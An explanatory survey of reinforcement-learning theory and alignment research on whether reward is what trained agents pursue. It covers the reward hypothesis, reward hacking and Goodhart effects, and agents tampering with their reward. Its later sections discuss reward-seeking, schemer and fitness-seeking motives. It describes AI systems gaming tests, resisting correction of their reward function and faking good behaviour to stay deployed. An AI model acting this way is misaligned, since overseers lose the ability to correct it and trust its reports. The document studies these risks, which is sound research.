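The restriction to model-free algorithms does not remove every counterexample either, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that itself learns from reward. Suppose designers use REINFORCE to train two networks to choose between two slot machines, only one of which pays, and they occasionally swap the machines. The first network is simple and has no memory, and it learns to choose the left machine. If the designers then freeze its weights and swap the machines, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, so it can learn that a run of zeros means the machines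 have been swapped. With its weights frozen, it will lose a few times, perhaps five, and then change to the other machine.

In this second network, reward is an input to the policy and affects its choices. But the network could be using past rewards only as evidence of which machine pays, much as de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism proposes. So the fact that a policy responds to reward doesn't establish whether reward is its goal.

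Commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Richard Ngo thought that part of the dispute was about wording. He recommended saying "the algorithm's target" or "the policy's target" and never "the agent's target", which could mean either. Evan Hubinger added that an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had already warned that nobody knew how to make a trained agent optimise a given reward function. Turner doubted that the mistake was only about wording, and admitted having made it even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

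A different reply is that an agent can pursue reward deliberately without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose an agent playing a video game refines its idea of success by watching what raises its reward, and then pursues that kind of success. We can predict much of its play without knowing why it wants to succeed. The retention policy in the corridor is such an agent. But the prediction fails if the agent's deeper motive rules out some ways of getting reward. For example, a player who wants a high score without cheating behaves like a reward maximiser only until it has a chance to cheat.

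### Desires that follow reward

An agent can also plan by predicted reward without trying to get reward. Byrnes illustrates this in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* with a planner that starts with no desires and a separate process, called a demon, that can edit them. The demon has access to the reward signal and to how far the planner is fulfilling its desires. If the planner gives a scenario 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. Because the demon has no understanding of the world, it uses a crude rule, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

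Byrnes describes a planner and a demon that together make up a reward-maximising agent. In programming terms, the planner's desires are learned predictions of reward, and the demon is the rule that corrects them. But the planner alone pursues the things it has come to desire, which have to be things it can represent, like food or friendship.

An agent can come to want the reward signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak kind, partly because reward will often arrive while the agent is thinking about something else. Timing may also matter if most of the credit goes to events just before the reward.

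Another reason is that an early desire tends to block later ones. A child learns that sweets bring reward, and soon predicts that reward correctly. Years later, the same person learns that eating sweets also triggers certain brain signals. Because the person already predicts the reward, there is no prediction error to learn from, and they don't come to desire the brain signals themselves.

Byrnes's planner would behave differently in the switch test from the planner whose model someone edited. Suppose it has learned to desire coins and is then told that only the switch now sends a signal. It adds this fact to its model of the world, but its desires don't change until a reward differs from what it predicted, so it walks to the coin. The planner with the edited model walks to the switch at once. Both choose by predicted reward, but only in the second planner can a new fact about the signal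 change that prediction before any reward arrives. Knowing that a system is "model-based" is therefore not enough to tell what it pursues.

However, Byrnes's planner may not want coins for long if learning continues. When it reaches the coin expecting a reward of 1 and gets 0, the demon starts to reduce the desire. A planner that understood this might try to stop the demon. Byrnes draws a comparison with people, few of whom would mind if their favourite flavour of ice cream changed, though a parent would mind very much if some process in their brain were gradually ending their love for their children. Byrnes expects an agent to protect its present desires by default, although it might come to approve of the demon's changes. For this reason, Byrnes is unsure whether a robot would try to seize a button that controls its reward.

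### Would training find the pursuit of reward?

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network's weights, should then come to favour the reward-seeking policy.

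Byrnes replied that an agent might learn to like completing the task before it had explored enough to find anything better. If it also understood its own training, it might avoid trying things that would change what it liked. Christiano thought this could work only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of training on human ratings, where an agent could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would score highest. Byrnes agreed that this was an advantage, other things being equal. But he said other influences on training could outweigh a slightly higher reward, such as regularisation, which often penalises large weights.

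The same discussion also covered which behaviours a policy gradient can strengthen. Wei Dai imagined an agent that can see its reward as a number in its input. A curious agent might notice the number and consider whether to raise it. Even if it decides not to, a small shift towards raising it would increase its reward, so training should push it that way. Quintin Pope objected that the algorithm can't detect this if the agent never acts to raise the number. His objection follows from the derivation, because the program estimates the gradient only from actions that the agent has taken. As Oliver Sourbut pointed out, however, much of the purpose of these algorithms is to explore, and in a neural network an update to one behaviour can alter others that the agent has never tried.

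Christiano's argument is strongest when the behaviour that earns reward in training often differs from doing the task, and the agent sometimes acts for the sake of reward. Turner's is strongest when earning reward closely matches doing the task, or when the agent never considers reward. In 2022, Turner believed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the algorithm to strengthen.

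### Language models that already know about reward

Turner has withdrawn that part of the argument, which relied on the assumption that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training, before it knew what reward was. People seem to fit this pattern, since they value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that such a model may have thoughts about reward from the start, and that training can strengthen them.

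A small calculation shows how much this matters. Treat two styles of reasoning as if they were two actions under a softmax policy. In one the model thinks about the task, which earns 0.8 on average, and in the other it thinks about what the grader wants, which earns 1. On average, an update changes the score for a style by

α × p × (r − r̄),

where p is how often the model uses the style, r is what the style earns, and r̄ is the average over both. If the model thinks about the grader a tenth of the time, r̄ is 0.82, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the score for that style rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.0018 per episode. If it does so once in a thousand episodes, the rise is about ninety times smaller. If it never does so, the score doesn't rise at all, however much the style would have earned. Turner's original argument assumed something close to the last case, and pretraining on text can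 move a model towards the first.

In this calculation, if thinking about the grader and thinking about the task earned the same reward, r would equal r̄ and training would strengthen neither on average. Training strengthens thinking about the grader only where it earns more reward than thinking about the task, or where the two occur together and the algorithm can't separate their effects on the reward.

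Since 2022, Turner has come to think that models are more likely to pursue reward, and gives two further reasons. A model may have learned from its training data the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may then act accordingly. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning, without such instructions, won't produce a reward optimiser, and still holds that reward isn't the optimisation target simply by definition.

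Recent language models often exploit flaws in their tests, and many readers thought this had already refuted the essay. Turner replies that almost all of it is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and doesn't show that a model cares about the reward signal.

Some commenters on Turner's revision doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One wrote that current models optimise reward only in a "very weak sense". They seem to aim to solve the task as the tests define it, which is closer to reward than to what people intended, but they probably wouldn't short-circuit the reward itself if they could. Another asked what anyone should do differently, given that a model in use usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers who expect a true reward optimiser should put more effort into making the reward function hard to tamper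 with and worry less about whether the model has learned some other goal. It added that future systems may keep learning while in use, and would then still have a signal to overwrite.

According to Turner, a model's motive is unclear even when it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Because all of these can lead to the same action, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, vary what a model believes and measure whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

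## What theorems say about reward and goals

If designers could write every goal as a reward function, and always wrote the right one, an agent that maximised reward would also serve the goal as well as possible. Researchers have proved results about both conditions. Most of these results compare policies by the reward they earn, so they apply to a trained agent only to the extent that its policy maximises reward.

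### Whether every goal can be a reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Silver and colleagues make a different claim in "Reward is enough", that intelligence serves to maximise reward. The reward hypothesis could be true even if this claim were false, because a reward function might express a goal perfectly without leading any agent to develop the abilities needed to achieve it.

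In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine the reward hypothesis with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is taken to mean following one particular policy, with a definite action in every state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward function for this, with +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other. But designers seldom want one exact course of behaviour. They may accept several, or consider some failures worse than others.

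Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent only through a reward function. They let her define the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn a higher return than every unacceptable one;
- as a ranking of policies, which may contain ties and gaps;
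- as a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or failing that, get halfway in under 20".

Alice's reward function has to be Markov, meaning the reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and Alice wants the agent to choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might press a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, and move to the other room whichever button it presses. Alice wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't mind which colour it presses in which room. K stands for a reward in the kitchen and H for a reward in the hall. If the robot starts in the kitchen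 and visits each room once, it earns the following.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return from one round |
|---|---|---|
| Red in kitchen, blue in hall | Yes | K(red) + γH(blue) |
| Blue in kitchen, red in hall | Yes | K(blue) + γH(red) |
| Red in both | No | K(red) + γH(red) |
| Blue in both | No | K(blue) + γH(blue) |

The two acceptable returns add up to K(red) + K(blue) + γH(red) + γH(blue), and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Later rounds don't change this, because they multiply all four returns by the same factor.

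Alice could solve the problem by adding the last button pressed to the robot's state. A Markov reward of 1 for pressing a different button from last time would then express the task. Other formalisms avoid the limit differently. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a designer who uses several reward functions at once can specify any set of deterministic policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, can express a ranking of policies that Markov rewards cannot, but fails to express another ranking that they can.

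Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks are inexpressible by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward function could express. The share that reward functions could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists.

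That algorithm requires a description of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write a reward function that is sure to express the task.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

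Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A preference between policies has to follow from the histories the policies produce, so Alice can't prefer one of two policies that differ only in a room the robot never enters. Given this, they prove that a goal is equivalent to maximising a Markov reward if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

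1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
3. **Independence.** A preference for A over B survives when a lottery mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third option.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
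5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function, u, that assigns a number to every history and ranks lotteries by their average utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With it, the utility of a history h with a step t in front is

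u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Applying the equation to each later step turns the utility of the whole history into a discounted sum of rewards. The discount can vary from step to step, unlike the usual constant γ. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar result, in which a plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom.

The button task violates the fifth axiom. Alice prefers blue in the hall after red in the kitchen, but red in the hall after blue in the kitchen. A discount factor can weaken a preference between the two ways of continuing, but can't reverse it.

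Critics have reasons to drop other axioms too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks justice and mercy are incomparable would drop the completeness axiom, because they may have no preference between a more just outcome and a more merciful one, yet not consider them equally good.

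Someone who thinks that no gain in one value can make up for a loss in another would reject continuity. For the email agent that must not reveal private messages, the best outcome is closing the deal and keeping the secret, the second best is keeping the secret without a deal, and the worst is revealing the secret. Continuity implies that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the middle one, so a small enough risk of disclosure is worth taking for the deal. A designer who would accept no such risk has a goal that no reward function expresses exactly. This is a precise version of the complaint that reward lets norms be traded off against other gains. In any one finite environment, however, a large enough penalty gives the same best policy as a strict ban, because the possible gains are limited and the risks can't be arbitrarily small.

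Limits on averages conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. One schedule earns £80 with 10 units and another earns £100 with 12, so the company prefers the first because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose the taxi stays parked on half of all days, chosen at random. The averages become £40 with 5 units and £50 with 6, both within the limit, so the company prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, which requires the company's preference to stay the same when both schedules are mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

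Bowling and colleagues accept that such goals fall outside the hypothesis. Their theorem shows exactly what someone gives up by writing a goal as a reward, but it doesn't show that people's goals satisfy the axioms. The theorem applies both to an agent's own preferences and to those of a designer who sends rewards to a separate agent. In the designer's case, a reward function can express the goal perfectly without training the agent to share it, as the rightward policy in the corridor illustrates.

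### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Even if a perfect reward function exists, designers usually have to work with a proxy, a reward function that only approximates it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward function. If a proxy is unhackable, changing the policy to raise the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

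"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

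Ignoring small differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, every room is worth 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. Switching from the kitchen and bedroom to the attic therefore raises the proxy score but nearly halves the true value.

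Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite Markov decision process, if the policies include all random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward function does or rate them all as equal, which makes it useless. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often, with discounting, the policy collects it. We can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and a reward function as a direction in which returns rise. Including all random policies makes small steps in every direction available, so if two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

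Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because small changes to a policy are still possible. Such changes may not be possible within a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set whose policies don't all behave alike has a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward function.

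Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This establishes that a bad change of policy exists, but not that training would ever produce it. They point out that their definition counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if it fails to reward an agent for solving climate change, which no agent is likely to do while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

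*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Optimisation must actually produce a worse policy, so the mere existence of one isn't enough.

### Why optimising a proxy helps and then harms

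Optimising a proxy often improves results at first and then makes them worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern with the same geometry of points and directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the rubbish robot has a ten-hour shift, which it can spend on large items, on small items or idle. The true reward is 1 for each hour on large items and 2 for each hour on small items. The scoring camera detects large items better, so the proxy reward is 3 for each hour on large items and 2 for each hour on small items. Suppose the robot starts idle, and training always changes its hours in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

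| Stage of training | Hours on large items | Hours on small items | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift becomes full | 6 | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the robot works more on both kinds of item, which raises both the proxy and the true value. Once the shift is full, it can raise the proxy further only by moving time from small items to large ones. Each hour moved adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true value.

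Karwowski and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy initially increases the true return if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the boundary of what is possible. Training must change direction when it reaches that boundary, and the new direction may lower the true return. A smaller angle makes this less likely. In their experiments on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true return ended below its peak 19.3% of the time, so the effect was common, but most proxies were safe to optimise fully.

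The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If designers know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the rubbish example, the angle is about 30 degrees and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 3.61 per unit until the shift is full and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training when the true reward peaks at 14.

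The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward function within the angle. If an hour on large items were really worth 4 and an hour on small items 1, the angle would be only about 20 degrees. Continuing would then have raised the true value from 28 to 40, and a designer who stopped at the 30-degree threshold would miss that gain. In the experiments, stopping early always prevented the decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

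Designers of a large system would find the angle hard to estimate. The explanation also assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path. Karwowski and colleagues tested it by computing policies for small environments at different strengths of optimisation, without training neural networks. A network might stop improving before it reached the harmful stretch, or jump past the good one.

### Means mistaken for ends

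Even a tiny error in the reward can do great damage if the goal is hard to reach often. In the stepping-stone example of Marklund and colleagues, the agent waits in a first state, crosses a stepping stone at a cost of 1, collects a large reward M and returns to the start. Suppose it has a 1% chance of leaving the first state at each step and M is 100. The best policy keeps going round, and its average reward per step is

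0.01 × (100 − 1) / (1 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

A designer confuses means with ends by rewarding a state partly for its value, which includes what it leads to. The stepping stone has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of the first state, because the 100 comes next. Let β be the degree of confusion, so that the proxy is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. If we set the value of the first state to 0, the stepping stone's proxy reward is

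−1 × (1 − β) + 97.06β = −1 + 98.06β.

| Degree of confusion | Average proxy reward for staying on the stone | Average proxy reward for going round | Best policy by the proxy | Its true average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.97 | Go round | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | Go round | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stay | −1 |

The best policy changes when β passes about 2%, and the true result goes directly from the best possible to the worst. Even playing perfectly, the agent can collect the 100 on fewer than one step in a hundred, but it can stand on the stone at every step. A small reward for standing there therefore adds up to more than a large reward for reaching the goal.

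Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and the first state is hard enough to leave. Otherwise the agent tolerates more error. For example, if the agent had a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the first state at each step and M were 20, the stepping stone would need a proxy reward above 1.25 to trap it.

Suppose a program uses the usual method to learn a reward function from people's choices. People compare single steps from the same state, and choose by the immediate reward plus the value of the state each step leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the program learns the value function itself and uses it as the reward. In the example, the agent then stays on the stone whenever M is more than about 1.01.

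They proved these results about failure for an environment with only three states, but similar behaviour has appeared in larger ones. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the agent would have received no more reward.

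In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a way to reward intermediate steps without changing how the reward function ranks policies. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and loses it on leaving, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Bonuses that the agent can keep collecting are risky because they can reward it for circling.

### Which designs give a reason to tamper

So far the reward function has stayed fixed while the agent acts, but Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse agents that can change it. These diagrams represent the agent's decisions, rewards and other events, with solid arrows showing which can influence which. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

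In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent's actions can affect its reward through the positions of the objects, as the designers intend, or through the parameters that set the reward for each kind of object. Tampering with those parameters may therefore also increase the reward. Everitt and colleagues examine four designs that remove or change this second causal path.

| What the agent maximises | Possible reason to influence the reward function | Best behaviour in the grid |
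|---|---|---|
| Reward from whichever function is running at the time (standard design) | To get more reward | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything |
| Reward by today's function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | To preserve today's function | Avoids the user's correction and collects rocks |
| Reward by today's function, planning as if it would never change | None | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
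| Reward by the intended function, which it infers from what the user does | To get better information about the user's intentions | Visits the user early and collects diamonds |
| Reward by the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | To get better information about what that function would have been | Collects diamonds |

The second and third rows differ only in how the agent plans. An agent that foresees a correction predicts that it would stop collecting rocks afterwards, which is bad according to its current reward function, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. An agent that ignores this possibility doesn't protect its reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that common algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that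 learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may account for them.

The conclusions in the lower four rows depend on assumptions about missing arrows. For example, for the agents that use today's reward function, the function must not directly affect the rest of the world. This assumption would fail if an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. An agent that seeks better information about the user's intentions might get it by harmful means, such as interrogating the user by force.

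A diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but it can't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. The diagrams describe what an agent is designed to maximise, which may differ from what a trained policy maximises.

### Better results from a different reward

Giving an agent the designer's own measure as its reward can be a mistake when the agent has limited memory, foresight or computing power, even though the results above make this look best whenever it is possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) show this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They separate the designer's reward function, which measures how well the agent does, from an internal reward function, which the agent tries to maximise. They then search for the internal function that produces the best result by the designer's measure.

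In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and can't remember which corridors it has checked. It plans far ahead, but in its model, what the bird sees at each moment is the complete state of the world.

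| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Limited bird, reward for eating only | 0.09 |
| Limited bird, best internal reward found | 745 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. This led the bird to search systematically, which partly made up for its lack of memory. When rewarded only for eating, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random.

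In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Changing the reward made no difference when the bird couldn't plan at all, or when it could plan eight steps or more, which was enough to reach any worm. The benefit was greatest in between. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without limits never need a different reward, but that limited agents do in many environments. They support this with experiments but don't prove it. Their search for a good reward also required simulating many birds with different rewards, which would take a lot of computation for a large system. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a program adjusts an extra reward while the agent is learning, to improve the agent's performance on the original task.

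*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, applies the same idea to evolution. Reproductive success is the measure, and an animal's inborn rewards are the internal function. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar for a look out of a window. On this account, exploring is rewarding in itself because animals that enjoyed it left more offspring. Food and novelty are both inborn rewards, and differ only in how directly they contribute to reproductive success.

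The worm experiment and Marklund and colleagues' work point to different conclusions about rewarding a means because they involve different agents. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so it will exploit any reward for a means that it can keep collecting. The bird in the worm experiment was limited and couldn't find the best policy for eating worms, so it helped to reward searching far more than eating. A bird with better memory and the same internal reward might find a route that offers more novelty and fewer worms. Sorg and colleagues chose a new internal reward for each planning depth, so their experiments don't show what happens when an agent becomes more capable and its reward stays the same.

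## Why different motives can earn the same reward

The theorems rank policies by the reward they earn, so they can't distinguish between two policies that earn the same reward for different reasons. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) examine which motives training is likely to produce when several would earn about the same reward.

### A causal graph for a coding agent

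In this model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Examples are the computations for recognising rubbish and reaching for it, which training strengthens in Turner's rubbish robot. Mallen and Shlegeris call this strengthening "behavioral selection" because the training algorithm responds to what the AI does, regardless of the thinking that led to it.

A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI believes will lead to some result. The result can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening bracket. The term describes only how the AI's choices depend on its beliefs, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a desire.

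To predict which motives will gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of what the AI's actions cause. Their example is a coding agent. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a program that rates its work. Some tests contain mistakes, so correct code fails them. The main path through the graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips.

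Deployment is the period when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company that built it. A pattern has "influence through deployment" if it affects the AI's behaviour during that period. Even a habit of writing tidy code could have this influence, so the phrase doesn't imply that the AI wants power. Reward leads to such influence because the training algorithm strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. Paperclips stand for any long-term result an AI might want.

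| What the AI seeks | Place on the graph | Does seeking it win influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the correct tests | Before reward | Partly, because other sources of reward remain |
| Passing every test and pleasing the reward model | Before reward | Yes, if it gives each the right weight |
| Reward | Just before influence | Yes |
| Influence in deployment | Influence itself | Yes |
| Paperclips in the long run | After influence | Yes, if the AI needs influence to get them |
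| A high number in the log of past rewards | On a side branch | Only while the AI can't simply edit the log |

The log is on a side branch because changing it doesn't change the reward that the algorithm uses. An AI that wants a high number in the log will usually try to pass tests, which raises both the number and the reward. If it finds a way to edit the log, it can get a high number without earning any reward, and training no longer strengthens the motive.

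Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of them mistaken, and a reward model gives up to 5 more points for work that looks good. An AI that wants only to write correct code passes nine tests and perhaps gets 3 points for a report that admits some doubts, or 12 points in total. An AI that seeks reward can get 15, and so can an AI that wants paperclips or one that likes passing tests and pleasing graders.

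The motive the designers intended earns the least in this example. Mallen and Shlegeris say that a flawed reward generally puts intended motives at a disadvantage, though it doesn't rule them out. Designers can reduce the disadvantage by correcting the reward. They can also tell the AI during training to do whatever passes the tests, so that an AI that follows instructions earns the full 15.

### Three families of motive

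Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive's "fitness" as how much the behaviour it produces helps to get that motive selected. They describe three families of motive that can have the highest fitness in this graph.

*Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something just before it on the graph, for its own sake. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which pursues success for its own sake, like an agent with the signal policy in the corridor.

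*Schemers* want something that comes later on the graph than influence. A schemer that wants to make paperclips tries to score well because a high score keeps it in use, and it may then gain the power to make them. Reward is a means to an end, as it is under the retention policy.

An *optimal kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. The coding agent might be motivated to make tests pass and to sound confident in its reports, without thinking about reward. Some of these motives may be active only in certain situations. The agent's behaviour can be an instrumental success relative to each narrow goal, as fetching the coin is under the coin policy. Its designers may not share those goals, since they don't want it to pass a mistaken test.

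Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes fitness-seeking AIs by whether they seek reward for the whole episode, the return on their present action, or influence in deployment. The first two kinds behave the same way if an episode has a single reward at the end. They can behave differently if an overseer rewards actions separately, because an AI that seeks only the return on its present action has no reason to help later actions earn their rewards.

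Seeking influence can even work better than seeking reward. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Suppose one action always returns 1 more than the average, while another has a 1% chance of returning 200 more and otherwise returns the average. The second action has the higher expected gain, 2 instead of 1. But if a gain of 1 is enough to reach the limit, the first action strengthens the pattern behind it a hundred times as often.

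Developers can look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse in order to stay in use. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. Developers who discard every AI that accepts will keep the well-behaved ones, along with any that refused in order to stay in use.

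### Simplicity and speed

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. A motive's fitness is like the evidence for a hypothesis, and everything else that makes the motive more or less likely to arise is like a prior. These other influences can decide between equally fit motives. They can also outweigh a difference in fitness, because training seldom reaches the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some exploits that would have been rewarded.

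Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because one goal that applies everywhere could take up less of the network than a long list of habits. It may also favour fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs a rule to stop pursuing reward when something else would serve its long-term goal better. If that situation never arises in training, the unused rule may gradually disappear, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. Redwood Research concedes that an influence-seeker's readiness to give up reward could disappear in the same way.

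In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith judges that the benefits of simplicity are quite small. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope object to appealing to simplicity at all. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then calling a motive simple only repeats that it is likely. If it means something else, someone has to show that networks are biased towards it. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer, by contrast, has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching.

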